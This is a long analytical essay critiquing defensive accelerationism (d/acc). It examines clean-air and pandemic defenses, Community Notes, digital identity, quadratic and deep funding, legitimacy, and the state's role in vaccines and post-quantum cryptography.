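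Scientists identified the virus's genetic sequence yesterday. Your pocket air tester can already download an update to detect it from a single breath or 15 minutes in a room. Within weeks, open instructions should be available for a vaccine that any modern medical facility could make. Most people do nothing yet and rely on the filters and ventilation around them. You have an immune condition, so the AI assistant on your own device recommends only the venues with the safest air. The assistant uses readings from many thousands of participants, and cryptography keeps their data private.

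Two months later the pandemic is over. About 60 percent of people had put on a mask when their tester beeped and stayed home when they tested positive. Heavy air filtering had already cut transmission, so this was enough to bring it below one new infection per case. Simulations suggest the disease could have been five times worse than Covid.

The sequencing, testers, filters and cryptography are technical, but thousands of people also had to share their readings, somebody had to install filters in the buildings years earlier, and most of the population had to believe a beep. The vaccine, which comes closest to satisfying the three rules, plays no part in the ending. The ending depends instead on masks and staying home, the kind of measure Weinberg hoped to avoid.

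In *The Vaccine Exception* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), Sarewitz explained why masks differ from vaccines. How well a mask works depends on its material, how and where people wear it, and how close together they stand, and he thought uncertainty about masks' effectiveness had changed little in a century. He added that getting Americans to wash their hands regularly took decades of public health messages. Vaccines need cooperation too, and Axios' *COVID vaccines show the promise — and limits — of technofixes* (2021) warned that distrust would severely limit even the best ones if millions of people refused them.

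Arithmetic shows how much the story depends on 60 percent compliance. Suppose that with the filters alone, each case would infect *R* other people. If a share *c* of the population follows the protocol, and the protocol prevents a share *e* of the infections those people would otherwise cause, the outbreak shrinks when *R*(1 − *ce*) is less than 1. With 60 percent compliance and a perfect protocol, *R* has to be below 2.5. If the protocol prevents only half of those infections, or if only 30 percent of people follow a perfect protocol, *R* has to be below about 1.4. This model leaves out the protection a mask gives its wearer, so it somewhat understates what the protocol can do.

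The same calculation also supports Buterin's side. Take a virus that would infect five people per case in unfiltered air. If 60 percent of people follow a perfect protocol, the filters need to prevent half of transmission. If nobody follows it, they need to prevent 80 percent. Better filters can therefore make up for missing cooperation in principle, and Buterin's story already allows for 40 percent of people ignoring the advice. But he doesn't explain why the other 60 percent comply, which is the story's weak point. He blames coercive Covid measures for a lasting political backlash, so he presumably needs people to comply voluntarily. That requires trust, which air testers don't provide.

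### Clean air

Clean indoor air is the best case for d/acc. Filters remove particles that carry viruses, and far-UVC lamps inactivate viruses with ultraviolet light while people are in the room. Both work whether or not people believe in them or know they are there. They satisfy the first rule fairly well for diseases that spread through shared air, though they do less against a cough at close range. The third rule is no obstacle, since engineers have long been improving filters.

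Complex Systems' *The economics of putting germicidal light in every room*, a podcast episode whose guests sell such lamps, illustrates the gap between typical and recommended ventilation. A typical insulated house gets about half an air change an hour and an office perhaps 1.5, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has set a target of 5 for buildings generally. Aircraft and hospitals get 10 to 20. In a well-mixed office, going from 1.5 to 5 would remove up to 70 percent of the airborne virus. That could stop a disease with an *R* of 3 if all infections happened through shared air in such offices, but people also talk face to face and go home to houses with worse ventilation.

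The second rule, on measurement, is harder to meet. In *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, jefftk (2026) disputed Damon Binder's analysis, which compared the two technologies by the air changes they deliver and found filtration cheaper. jefftk replied that Binder had priced far-UVC using a $2,500 lamp when a much cheaper one was available, that filters are noisy, and that lamps do far better in large rooms. Engineers can settle most of this with instruments, but the result that matters is the number of infections prevented, which is much harder to count because people who work in clean air also ride buses and eat with their families.

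The noise is a social problem as well as a technical one, because people turn off loud machines. Far-UVC lamps also raise both kinds of problem. They produce chemical byproducts, so installers need to provide ventilation, and the public needs some assurance that the lamps are safe. These demands are still much smaller than asking everyone to wear a mask. Cleaning the air replaces a decision that millions of people must keep making with one that a building's owner makes once, roughly as Weinberg thought the intrauterine device replaced repeated decisions about birth control with a single one.

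The strongest reply to the solutionism critique is that measures that work without trust are valuable when people distrust their government and each other, and that people would die while waiting for better politics. Morozov's charge that the solution distorts the problem is weak when applied to equipment that prevents infection, since hardly anyone sees hidden value in catching a virus at school. The equipment still involves some politics, because schools and landlords have to install it and someone has to pay for it.

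### Notes that opponents approve

Community Notes needs much more cooperation than a filter does. Anyone on X can apply to write and rate notes on potentially misleading posts. Blockworks' *Vitalik Buterin offers rosy views on Twitter's Community Notes* reports that Buterin likened its reliance on community involvement to that of certain crypto projects. In *Community Notes*, a talk at an Ethereum conference, Baxter (2024) presented the need for approval from both sides as a way to keep the system neutral.

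The published algorithm tests for that approval by breaking each rating into parts. It estimates how generous the rater usually is, how well the note's slant matches the rater's own, and how helpful the note is after removing those two effects. Only the last estimate counts toward publishing the note, so a thousand people from one camp cannot get a note published just by all rating it helpful.

The Community Notes software writes no notes and checks no facts. It needs volunteers from opposing camps who are sometimes willing to agree, readers who take the notes seriously, and an owner who keeps the system running. It meets the first rule only in part, because choosing a note that both sides like doesn't necessarily change what readers believe. The second rule is also a problem. A good test would measure how many accurate notes appear, how soon they appear, and how much less the posts spread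 afterwards, but critics who disagree about which notes are accurate will also disagree about how many there are. Buterin's 2025 report that Community Notes was "continuing to shine" is an endorsement and can't replace such a test.

Community Notes is closer to a political institution whose rules are written in software than to a technological fix. Morozov could object that it changes the problem from finding out what is true to finding out what both sides will accept, so a true note may never appear when one side is firmly wrong. But a jury that must reach a unanimous verdict has a similar weakness, and few people would call it a technological fix. Community Notes should be judged by whether its rules are good, and it helps that anyone can read them.

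### Proving that one is a person

The critique is strongest when applied to digital proof of identity, and Buterin has made much of the argument himself. Online forums and votes need some protection from people who create thousands of fake accounts. A government or company can issue each person one credential, and a zero-knowledge proof lets the holder show a site that they have one and haven't already used it there, without giving their name. In his 2025 follow-up, Buterin counts the arrival of such proofs in government ID as progress for d/acc.

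Five months later, in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), he argued that the cryptography solves many important problems but leaves serious ones unsolved. He thought most of the risk came from insisting on one identity per person, whether the issuer relies on passports or biometrics. Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks in ZK-based one-ID-per-person systems* reported that he made a few criticisms of World, a company that scans people's irises to check that they are unique. People who want to speak under a pseudonym usually need more than one account. In a passage that DL News quoted, he warned that if everyone knows you have exactly one, "you can be coerced into revealing it".

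The charge that defensive accelerationism treats political problems as engineering problems is almost exactly Morozov's objection. The designer of a voting system sees a person with several accounts as an error to remove, but for a dissident or a gay teenager, the second account may be the only safe place to talk. A cryptographic proof that each user is a unique person can work perfectly and still leave them worse off, because it hides their name from the website but not from an employer or a policeman who demands to see their phone.

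Buterin's alternative keeps some of the ambiguity. He thinks getting *N* identities should ideally take *N*² units of effort or money. Three identities would then take 9 units, which an ordinary person could manage, while a thousand would take a million. A flat fee per account would be worse, because a rich attacker could buy as many as they liked and a poor user might be unable to afford one. He admits that the ideal is hard to achieve and proposes to approximate it with "pluralistic identity", in which several kinds of ID coexist and none becomes universal. Some could rely on people vouching for others they know.

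By the three rules, proof of identity does well as cryptography but badly as a remedy. Anyone with the training can check a proof, but no proof shows whether its holder rented the credential to a stranger or acted under threat, and people disagree about how much anonymity is worth. Buterin argues against single identities by reasoning about incentives, but records of wrongful rejections and forced disclosures would be a better guide to the size of the risks. Reducing those risks also requires measures that code can't provide, such as a right of appeal for people wrongly rejected and a law against demanding someone's credentials.

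### Tools for deciding together

Supporters' second reply is that d/acc has always included tools for deliberation, such as Pol.is, which searches for common ground. Buterin also credits a treaty with the recovery of the ozone layer. Someone who believed that devices could replace politics would not do that, and would have little use for Pol.is.

A sympathetic writer finds d/acc's tools for collective decisions underdeveloped. *d/acc*, a chapter of the online book *Technological Metamodernism*, is a dialogue between a reader and a guide named Hilma. Hilma describes Bangkok in 2045, with air sensors, open designs for medicines and new voting systems. The reader finds the sensors convincing but says the tools for collective decisions felt "almost like stage props". Hilma agrees, and calls this d/acc's "most significant unfinished business". She recommends Audrey Tang and Glen Weyl's work on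 Plurality, which starts from the question of how people who differ can decide things together. Tang used Pol.is for large public consultations as Taiwan's digital minister.

People in her Bangkok also quarrel more than those in Buterin's city of 2042. Their disputes are ordinary political ones, and the defensive technology has produced some of them. The neighborhood energy network fails twice in a year, and people argue over prices, priority and who should pay for the connection to the regional grid. After a cyberattack locks some customers out of their money for three days, some people want to return to a centralized system.

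Tools for deliberation can help people see what they agree on, but they don't give anyone the power to act on it. Pol.is might show that nearly every tenant in a building wants air filters. If the landlord refuses, the tenants still need a lease clause or building code that requires the filters.

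## Who gets to choose which technologies are accelerated?

Tenants helped choose the people who wrote a building code that requires air filters, and they can campaign to change it. That gives the code one advantage over a gift of better filters from an unelected donor.

The legitimacy objection to d/acc starts from this difference. Technologies shape the lives of people who never chose them, so deciding which ones arrive first is a form of power over others, and it needs some authorization. Nielsen came close to raising this objection against d/acc by name when he grouped it with views in which technology is something done to most people. The fullest versions of the objection are about farm machines, factories and the AI industry rather than d/acc.

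### A machine for picking tomatoes

Winner (1986) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that a machine can settle an issue in a community before anyone has debated it. One of his examples is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s onward. It cuts the plants and shakes the fruit loose so roughly that breeders had to produce tougher, less tasty tomatoes. The harvester saved about $5 to $7 a ton over hand picking, but each one cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only for large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the harvest grew. By the late 1970s, mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

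Nobody had planned this, and two scholars who studied the case found that the inventors had not meant to concentrate the industry. But Winner thought that adopting such a technology requires reasons as serious as those given for an important new law. Later design choices can matter as much. When engineers added electronic sorters to the harvester, they again shifted the balance of wealth and power in California farming.

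Lawyers for a group of farm workers sued the university for spending tax money on machines that benefited a few private interests. The university replied that accepting their argument "would require elimination of all research with any potential practical application". That exaggerates the workers' demand, since they objected to public money for a particular kind of research. But the university had a point, because almost any useful invention puts somebody out of work.

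Defensive technologies can make some people safer partly at the expense of others who had no say. When a prosperous neighborhood installs its own solar panels and batteries, for example, fewer customers are left to share the cost of the regional grid, and their bills may rise.

The stakes are higher for tools that people use to make decisions. In *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue that philosophers have read Winner too narrowly, focusing on single devices and their immediate effects. They want more attention to how technologies help create the conditions that make politics possible. Several d/acc tools do this by design. Proof-of-identity systems determine who counts as one person, and Community Notes determines what counts as agreement. Whoever chooses the design therefore sets some of the rules for later decisions.

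The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson made the broader historical case in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). In an excerpt, *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, they write that the direction of digital technology "must not be the sole decision of a handful of entrepreneurs and engineers". But Acemoglu told Viswanath in the interview *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People* that the future of technology is "not something we can all democratically vote on". They want countervailing power instead, modeled on the American labor movement after the Second World War, which accepted new machinery but insisted that employers train workers to use it and pay them accordingly. This gave workers a large say in how the machines affected them, even though they never voted on the machines.

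In his *Book review*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that the historical examples in Acemoglu and Johnson's book don't show out-of-touch technologists inventing the wrong things. He also thinks the book gives little support for its central claim that society can push entrepreneurs toward technologies that help workers instead of replacing them. If he is right about this second point, it would also weaken the case for d/acc, because Buterin too assumes that people can steer technology on purpose.

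### Good results and fair procedures

A decision can be legitimate because it serves people well or because they had a fair part in making it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called these output and input legitimacy. The philosopher Seth Lazar, writing about AI, asks what people use power for, how they use it, and who has the right to use it. D/acc sets out in detail what power should be used for, which is protecting people and distributing control. It partly covers how power should be used, by calling for open work and published results, but barely addresses who has the right to use it.

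Supporters could reply that results matter most. If a filter prevents infections in a school, the children benefit no matter who chose it. Fair procedures also sometimes lead to bad choices, and a frightened majority might well vote for mass surveillance. Pandemics threaten the whole world, which no existing legislature represents, so a donor who waited for a global mandate to study airborne disease would never start.

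But good results can't justify a choice in advance, when people still disagree about what the results will be or which ones they want. A donor with an excellent record also has no obligation to stop after a bad decision. Buterin can't dismiss concerns about procedure, because he raises them himself. He criticized OpenAI's board partly for its secrecy, and in *d/acc: one year later* he rejects concentrating power in a "singular elite that decides what is true, false, good or evil".

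### What counts as defensive

In many cases, calling a technology defensive is a prediction about who will use it and how others will respond. Some technologies are easier to classify, such as clean water, which threatens no one. If "defensive" covered only a clear class of technologies like these, which nobody had good reason to refuse, choosing among them would be closer to applying a rule than to using discretion, and d/acc would need less authorization.

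Missile shields, which Buterin lists under physical defense, are an old example of a defensive technology that can also help an attacker. A country with a good shield can strike first with less fear of retaliation, so its rivals may reasonably see the shield as part of an attack. Similarly, a researcher who finds a software flaw learns both what to repair and how to break in. Even a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, which may leave people who are slow to install it worse off than before.

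Pathogen research is even harder to judge. Buterin treats gain-of-function work as a possible cause of the Covid pandemic, but scientists who do it describe it as defense because it may warn them which viruses to prepare for. In 2023, Buterin's fund Balvi gave $15 million to found an institute for airborne disease at UC San Diego. Its researchers study how long microbes survive in the air, how far they travel, and how heat and humidity affect them, which engineers need to know to design ventilation. Some of this knowledge could also interest someone who wanted to infect a crowd, though they would need much more to do it. The institute has to publish in open-access journals and put the rights to its equipment in the public domain. These conditions spread the benefits widely but make it harder to withhold findings or designs. The grant seems worthwhile, but a public biosecurity board might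 have attached different conditions.

Buterin also counts brain-computer interfaces as d/acc. He thinks they could help people communicate their thoughts and intentions in much more detail, and he hopes they will eventually let humans work so closely with AI that it does not displace them. A device that conveys a person's intentions to a friend might also convey them to an interrogator or an employer. Whether it is defensive depends largely on whether the wearer is free to switch it off. Engineers can provide a switch, but only law or custom can stop an employer from forbidding workers to use it.

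Kevin Owocki, who co-founded the open-source funding platform Gitcoin, has tried to turn such judgments into a method. In *d/acc Ecosystem* (2026), he points out that a successful defense is hard to measure because the harm it prevents never happens. A network that monitors for new diseases may operate for decades before a pandemic shows its value. Some benefits also appear only at scale. Encrypting messages makes one person slightly safer, but it changes what a government can do only when everyone does it. He suggests asking what threat a technology addresses, how much it helps attackers as well as defenders, whether ordinary people can get it, whether it removes single points of failure, and what it has already achieved.

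On the same day in April 2026, Gitcoin published a second essay, *The d/acc Ecosystem*, which Owocki wrote with Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes about catastrophic risk. Owocki and Schmachtenberger (2026) call d/acc "a banner without an army" and say nobody has comprehensively mapped the field or checked which projects are "acceleration wearing a defensive mask". They want every entry on a map of the field to include two sentences explaining which attack the project defends against and how. Vetting would then cover whether the product works, whether it would stay defensive if it succeeded, and whether it can support itself financially.

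Their example shows how hard the middle question is. They warn that people could repurpose a deepfake detector to make better deepfakes, and a few paragraphs later they call deepfake detection "legitimately defensive". Both statements may be true, since much depends on who can obtain the detector. But an investor or a grant committee still has to make one decision, and two honest reviewers could follow the method and disagree.

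The essay's proposal for who should vet projects is more worrying. Owocki and Schmachtenberger want a single entity to do the vetting and assemble the funding, and they expect it to become "the central coordination point for the d/acc ecosystem". They ask for a transparent and participatory process, but a movement that distrusts central authorities would still depend on one for its working definition of defense. Gitcoin would also have an interest in that definition, since *d/acc Market Map* (Owocki, 2026) lists Gitcoin's grant rounds and identity system among the examples of d/acc already in use. Several competing maps would suit the philosophy better, though this would duplicate some work.

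### Whose money it is

At present, Buterin's choices matter most. Owocki reports that Buterin's two science funds, Balvi and Kanro, have distributed over $400 million for open-source work on biosecurity, pandemic prevention and indoor air. Quadratic funding, the democratic alternative that Buterin helped invent, lets donors decide together. Gitcoin, the best-known platform for it, has used it to distribute over $60 million.

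The size of this budget depended heavily on luck. The Shiba Inu windfall began when the coin's creators sent Buterin half of the supply. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*, he expected the bubble to burst, sold some of the coins, and divided the rest between CryptoRelief, an Indian medical charity, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats to human survival. The institute got around $500 million for its half, far more than he had thought possible.

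Part of the Indian money then came back to Buterin. Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research* reports that CryptoRelief gave him $100 million in January 2022 for projects he preferred. In June 2023 the charity's founder, Sandeep Nailwal, announced another $90 million, to which Buterin added $10 million. Buterin explains in Haig's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics* that Covid is a global problem and needs a global solution. His argument is sensible, and people in India would also benefit from better vaccines. Still, two men agreed to move $190 million from a charity for India to global research, and neither the patients nor any public body had a formal say.

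Balvi was built to decide quickly. In *Early stage funding markets for science*, Asparouhova (2023) names Buterin as both Balvi's key person and its main funder. She lists grants of up to $4 million, which the San Diego gift later far exceeded, and says that Balvi announced its first recipients two months after it started. She found that funders of early-stage science generally prefer a champion to a consensus. This gives unusual ideas a chance that a committee might deny them, but it also means that a project can win support because one reviewer loves it, even if the others are doubtful.

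Buterin has sometimes let others choose. Patient-Led Research Collaborative's *Balvi Funding Press Release* (2022) describes a $3 million gift to a group of researchers who have long Covid. The group planned to give $2 million of it to six biomedical projects chosen by a panel of patient-researchers, and to have patients help design and analyze each study. Buterin still chose the group and the disease, but the people with the most at stake picked the projects. This is about as close as private giving comes to Acemoglu and Johnson's countervailing power.

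His later giving has been more personal. In January 2026 he set aside 16,384 ether, Ethereum's currency, for open and secure technology in fields he named, from chips and operating systems to biotech and public health. Crypto Valley Journal's *Vitalik Buterin sells over 17,000 ETH for roughly $35 million* reports that the Ethereum Foundation was cutting its spending and that he took on work it would otherwise have handled as special projects.

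None of this is unusual for philanthropy. Asparouhova cites an analysis of nearly 70,000 American nonprofits that gave or received science funding between 2010 and 2019, in which 200 funders supplied two thirds of the money. Even the US National Science Foundation skips outside review for its emergency grants. Buterin's case stands out because his movement promises to spread power and because he has spent years designing ways for large donors to give up control.

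### Counting donors more than dollars

Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding in 2018. Donors give what they like to the projects they like, and a sponsor adds a subsidy. If the gifts to a project are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the formula sets the project's total funding at

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

One hundred people who give $1 each produce a total of 100², or $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy, while one person who gives $100 produces no subsidy. Sponsors seldom have enough money to pay the full subsidies under the formula, so they usually divide a fixed pool in the same proportions.

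The square roots are meant to correct for people giving too little to public goods, which happens because each donor counts only the benefit to themselves. Let *S* be the sum of the square roots. One more dollar from donor *i* then raises total funding by *S*/√*c*ᵢ dollars, so a selfish donor stops giving when an extra dollar of funding is worth √*c*ᵢ/*S* to them. These fractions add up to 1 across all donors, so when everyone has stopped giving, one more dollar of funding is worth one dollar to the whole group, which is the standard economic test for the right amount of a public good.

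The proof assumes that donors know what a project is worth to them and act independently. It also measures worth by what people are willing to pay, which depends on how much money they have, so a poor family may need clean air more than a rich one and still give less.

Fraud is the obvious weakness. The person with $100 can pose as 100 people who give $1 each, which raises the recommended total to $10,000. Organizers therefore need to know that donors are distinct people, which brings back the problems of digital identity. Buterin's suggestion that getting *N* identities should take *N*² units of effort would solve part of the problem. If a project has no other donors, *N* false ones giving $1 each bring it $*N*², so the fraud doesn't pay when the identities also cost $*N*². But it can still pay when the project has real supporters, because each false donor also raises the subsidy on the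 real donors' gifts. Adding one false $1 donor to 100 real ones raises the recommended total by $201.

Collusion is harder to stop because everyone involved may be real. Suppose ten friends each have a project and $10 to spend. If each gives only to their own, every project gets $10. If each instead gives $1 to all ten, every project has ten donors and receives $100 under the formula. The friends have still spent only $100 between them, but they have collected $900 in subsidy. Owocki's map includes a partial remedy called MACI, a voting system that prevents people from proving how they voted. Vote buyers then can't check that sellers kept their word, but friends who trust each other can still collude because they don't need proof.

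In the 2025 essay, Buterin himself accepts the criticism that quadratic funding quickly becomes a popularity contest, in which projects must put a lot of effort into campaigning. Apps that people see every day do well, and the obscure software they depend on gets nothing. For example, if 1,000 of an app's 10,000 users each give $1, the recommended funding is $1 million, but if an air-quality standard protects a million people and 200 of them each give $1, it is $40,000. This is a particularly serious problem for d/acc because people notice defenses least when they work.

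The same example shows how low turnout can let a few hundred organized donors outweigh a much larger public that has never heard of the vote. The formula has no quorum, and it squares the support of those who take part. Owocki's map gives the dollars distributed but not how many people took part or what share they were of the people affected. Without such figures, supporters of quadratic funding can claim that it is more open than a single donor, but not that it represents the public.

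The sponsor also keeps control of the agenda. *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (Mathilda DV.eth, 2026) proposed replacing Gitcoin's large rounds with a yearlong campaign on one domain, with monthly campaigns on parts of it. In the forum discussion of the proposal, a contributor argued for treating localism as a core part of d/acc because centralized institutions and long supply chains are fragile. Whoever decides whether localism is a core part of d/acc also decides which projects donors can choose from. By July, according to *Gitcoin Reboot Update* (2026), Gitcoin was planning a platform to help professionals who had lost work to AI find jobs and mutual aid in their own cities. The new aim may be good, but a donor who cared about vaccines had little control over the change.

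### Paying for results

Retroactive funding rewards projects for what they have already achieved. Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, has given out more than 60 million of its OP tokens this way in seven rounds. Owocki thinks the method suits d/acc, because it's easier to judge what a project has done than what it promises to do. It also helps reviewers tell defensive tools from offensive ones, since they can see whether people have used a tool for attack. But by then the tool exists, and withholding a reward won't take it out of use. Somebody also has to pay for the work before the reward arrives, which favors people who have savings or investors. And defenses against rare disasters may go decades without results to show.

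Optimism relies on a fairly small group of expert badge holders to judge projects. Buterin thinks this makes the judging less of a popularity contest but makes close personal ties to the judges more valuable.

Buterin designed deep funding, his latest attempt, to try to reduce both problems. He starts from evidence that people answer big questions badly. In a well-known study, people offered roughly $80 to save birds whether the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Jurors in deep funding therefore judge whether project A or project B contributed more to some outcome C, and by how much, rather than what a project is worth to humanity. A graph of which projects depend on which others is then used to combine these comparisons into an overall division of the money.

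Such a graph may need far more comparisons than any jury could make, so anyone can submit an AI model that fills in all of them. The jurors answer a small random sample, with time to think about each question, and the mechanism gives most weight to the combination of models that best matches their answers. Buterin describes the AIs as the engine and the humans as the steering wheel. Bribing a juror should be less useful because no juror knows in advance which questions will come up.

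This is promising for software, since programs list the other programs they rely on. A d/acc version would need an outcome C such as "protection from pandemics", and the jurors would have to decide whether a particular piece of virus research contributed to it or made it worse. The mechanism could combine their judgments, but it couldn't define defense for them. Someone would also have to choose the outcome and the jury. The design allows jurors to be drawn by lot from the people affected, which would partly answer the legitimacy objection.

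### Does anyone need permission?

Many supporters would reject the premise of the objection. They would argue that building something useful needs no more permission than publishing a book, since books have changed how people live at least as much as most machines have, and no one thinks authors should need a vote before publishing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a related complaint in its review of *Power and Progress*, accusing Acemoglu and Johnson of seeing no significant difference between a private choice and a government command backed by force.

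This reply covers much of d/acc, including the essays, most of the research, and any product that people can decline without losing much. The tomato harvester shows its limit. Every grower who bought one did so freely, but the thousands who left the business, and the workers who lost their jobs, had no comparable choice. This suggests that the state or the growers owed the workers something, such as retraining, though it doesn't prove that the public should have been able to veto the machine. The reply fails when people can't refuse. Once a pension office accepts only one kind of digital ID, designing that ID is much more like passing a law than publishing a book.

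Supporters can add that many independent funders are safer than one committee, because a project that one funder turns down can go to another. Many of the scientists Asparouhova interviewed said their work wouldn't have happened without the new programs. But the funders aren't fully independent of each other. Buterin was a major funder of three of the 16 initiatives she profiles, and Schmidt Futures of five. Another initiative, the Future Fund, closed after its backers' cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. The Ethereum Foundation's *Project Odin* (2026) calls ad-hoc funding "fragile, political, and cyclical" and offers a few of the foundation's grantees two years of help in finding other sources of money.

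Even when funders are truly independent, having many of them is an advantage only for some kinds of project. If ten funders judge separately and each has a 10 percent chance of backing an odd proposal, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. That helps if the proposal is an unfashionable idea for a better air filter. But if it's a dangerous experiment that each funder has a 10 percent chance of mistaking for a safe one, at least one will probably make that mistake. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic person ends up deciding for everyone. Plural funding therefore suits filters and masks much better than it suits pathogen research, where a single committee with the power to refuse has advantages.

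Legislatures also choose badly. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves write that government "cannot be the nerve center of innovation", and they want it to set rules and incentives while private firms do the inventing. So the two sides agree more than the objection suggests about who should pick individual projects. But pointing out that legislatures choose badly only answers an argument about results, not one about accountability. Voters can remove legislators but not donors, although donors can't tax or imprison people.

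Buterin similarly distinguishes building things from making rules. He now worries about how the Future of Life Institute uses the fortune he gave it, since the institute has shifted from research toward political campaigning over AI. CryptoPotato quotes him warning that political action "with big money pools" can produce authoritarian and fragile solutions. He prefers to fund defensive tools, which people can usually choose not to use.

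Some of Buterin's own proposals would bind people who never agreed to them. One would make the owners of hacked equipment liable for the damage, and the soft pause would bind far more people. In one version of the pause, industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three major international bodies to keep running, with at least one of the bodies having no military ties. Neither the freedom to publish nor a variety of funders could justify shutting down the world's industrial AI hardware, and Buterin doesn't say who would choose the three bodies or how anyone could appeal their decisions.

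## Does it underrate the state?

A pause on AI chips would work only if governments enforced it, and governments have been responsible for most of the defenses that protected whole populations. City waterworks did much to end cholera and typhoid in rich countries. Health ministries working through the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicated smallpox. An encrypted phone protects its owner without government action, but protecting everybody has usually taken public money, public purchasing, standards and some enforcement.

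The objection is that d/acc names useful devices but neglects the state, the institution that gets them to people. Worse, it may weaken the agencies its own projects depend on by turning gifted engineers against government. Nobody prominent has made this argument at length against d/acc by name. The person who comes closest is a supporter, a public-sector technologist in Taiwan who has wondered whether a government project can count as d/acc at all. Most of the argument comes from research on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, and that research is not about Buterin.

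In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two things people mean by a strong state. Despotic power is what rulers can do without consulting anyone. Infrastructural power is the ability to carry out decisions throughout a society, such as collecting a tax or vaccinating a province. Modern democracies have little despotic power and a great deal of infrastructural power. Buterin's warnings are mostly about despotic power, while the defenses he wants often need infrastructural power, and he seldom separates the two.

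In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin says he believes in a far brighter future and rejects settling for today's world with only "less greed and more public healthcare." That context makes the remark weaker evidence for the objection than it looks. In the same passage, he also calls for "active human intention" in choosing which technologies to develop. He doesn't say whose intention he means, and in public health it has usually been a government's.

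He also credits the past century's rise in life expectancy to food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure. Public works make up much of that list. The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in 2005 that filtering and chlorinating water caused nearly half of the fall in deaths in large American cities in the early twentieth century. A later reanalysis by Anderson, Charles and Rees found a much smaller effect on total mortality, so the share is uncertain, but households could not have filtered a city's water supply on their own.

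### A vaccine in eleven months

Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and American regulators authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 11. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the speed showed what technology can do, since the method used to make the vaccine had matured only in the past decade. That is true, but the US government was also a very large buyer of the vaccine.

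Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced in May 2020, backed six vaccines of three designs. It paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked, risking taxpayers' money to avoid months of waiting for production after a successful trial. Pfizer took no US money for development, though the German government supported its partner BioNTech. But Pfizer had a US order worth $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable once regulators authorized the vaccine. Two of the six vaccines won US authorization within the year, two more did so later, and two never did.

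In a 2023 *BMJ* paper, Lalani and colleagues calculated that the US government spent $31.9 billion on the mRNA vaccines. It spent only $337 million, about 1 percent, before the pandemic. Of the rest, $29.2 billion bought doses and $2.2 billion paid for clinical trials.

Companies would have built some vaccine factories anyway, but too few and too late. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2021 that capacity for three billion vaccine courses a year was worth more than $5,800 per course to the world in lives and economic activity. Manufacturers were charging $6 to $40 per course. A firm deciding whether to build a second production line before its trial results arrive weighs the cost against the price it can charge, while a government can weigh it against the benefit to the world.

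The money bought large trials, which an open-source project lacked. In July 2020 a group of scientists called RaDVaC published instructions for a nasal vaccine that people could mix themselves, and several members took it. They were months ahead of Pfizer. But Pfizer tested its vaccine in a trial with about 44,000 volunteers, and Moderna in one with about 30,000. RaDVaC had no trial of that kind, so nobody learned whether its vaccine prevented disease.

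The American state was much worse at delivery. Officials had aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a first dose by then. State health departments had asked Congress for $8.4 billion to run the campaign and had received $340 million by mid-December. After Congress paid, the pace rose to more than 3 million doses a day in April. Estimates of the lives saved vary widely. Watson and colleagues put the figure at 14.4 million worldwide in the first year, counting only reported Covid deaths. Ioannidis and colleagues later estimated 2.5 million through 2024, which would still justify the expense many times over.

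Donald Trump launched Warp Speed in his first term, but in his second the government turned against mRNA vaccines. In May 2025 the US health department canceled $766 million in awards to Moderna for pandemic flu vaccines, and in August it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that the vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections, which most vaccine researchers dispute.

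Both sides can cite the cancellations. A decentralist can say that a defense with one main funder lasts only as long as that funder supports it. A defender of the state can point to the replacement funding. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund that itself relies heavily on governments, offered Moderna about $54 million for a late-stage influenza trial, or 7 percent of what the US government had withdrawn. The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson treat state capacity as a stock that governments build up before they know what they will need it for. On that view, the cancellations depleted capacity that had taken years to build, and private donors could not rebuild it.

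### Changing the world's locks

Most online security still relies on RSA and elliptic curves, methods that a large quantum computer could break. Nobody has built one, but an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it if one is built. The US standards agency NIST opened a public contest for replacements in 2016, accepted 69 entries from around the world, and published three standards in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The third, SLH-DSA, uses hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse.

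Late in 2026, AI models produced two sets of findings about cryptography. On November 30, the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results discovered by an unreleased model. The main result is a quasi-polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind the new cryptographic standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For a problem of size *n*, the number of steps grows roughly like 2 to the power (log *n*)^*c*, for some constant *c*, instead of 2 to a power proportional to *n*. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by an independent panel of cryptographers, concluded that at the sizes in use the new attack would take vastly more computation than older ones, which are themselves impractical. The panel recommended continuing the move to the new standards while adding others built on different mathematics.

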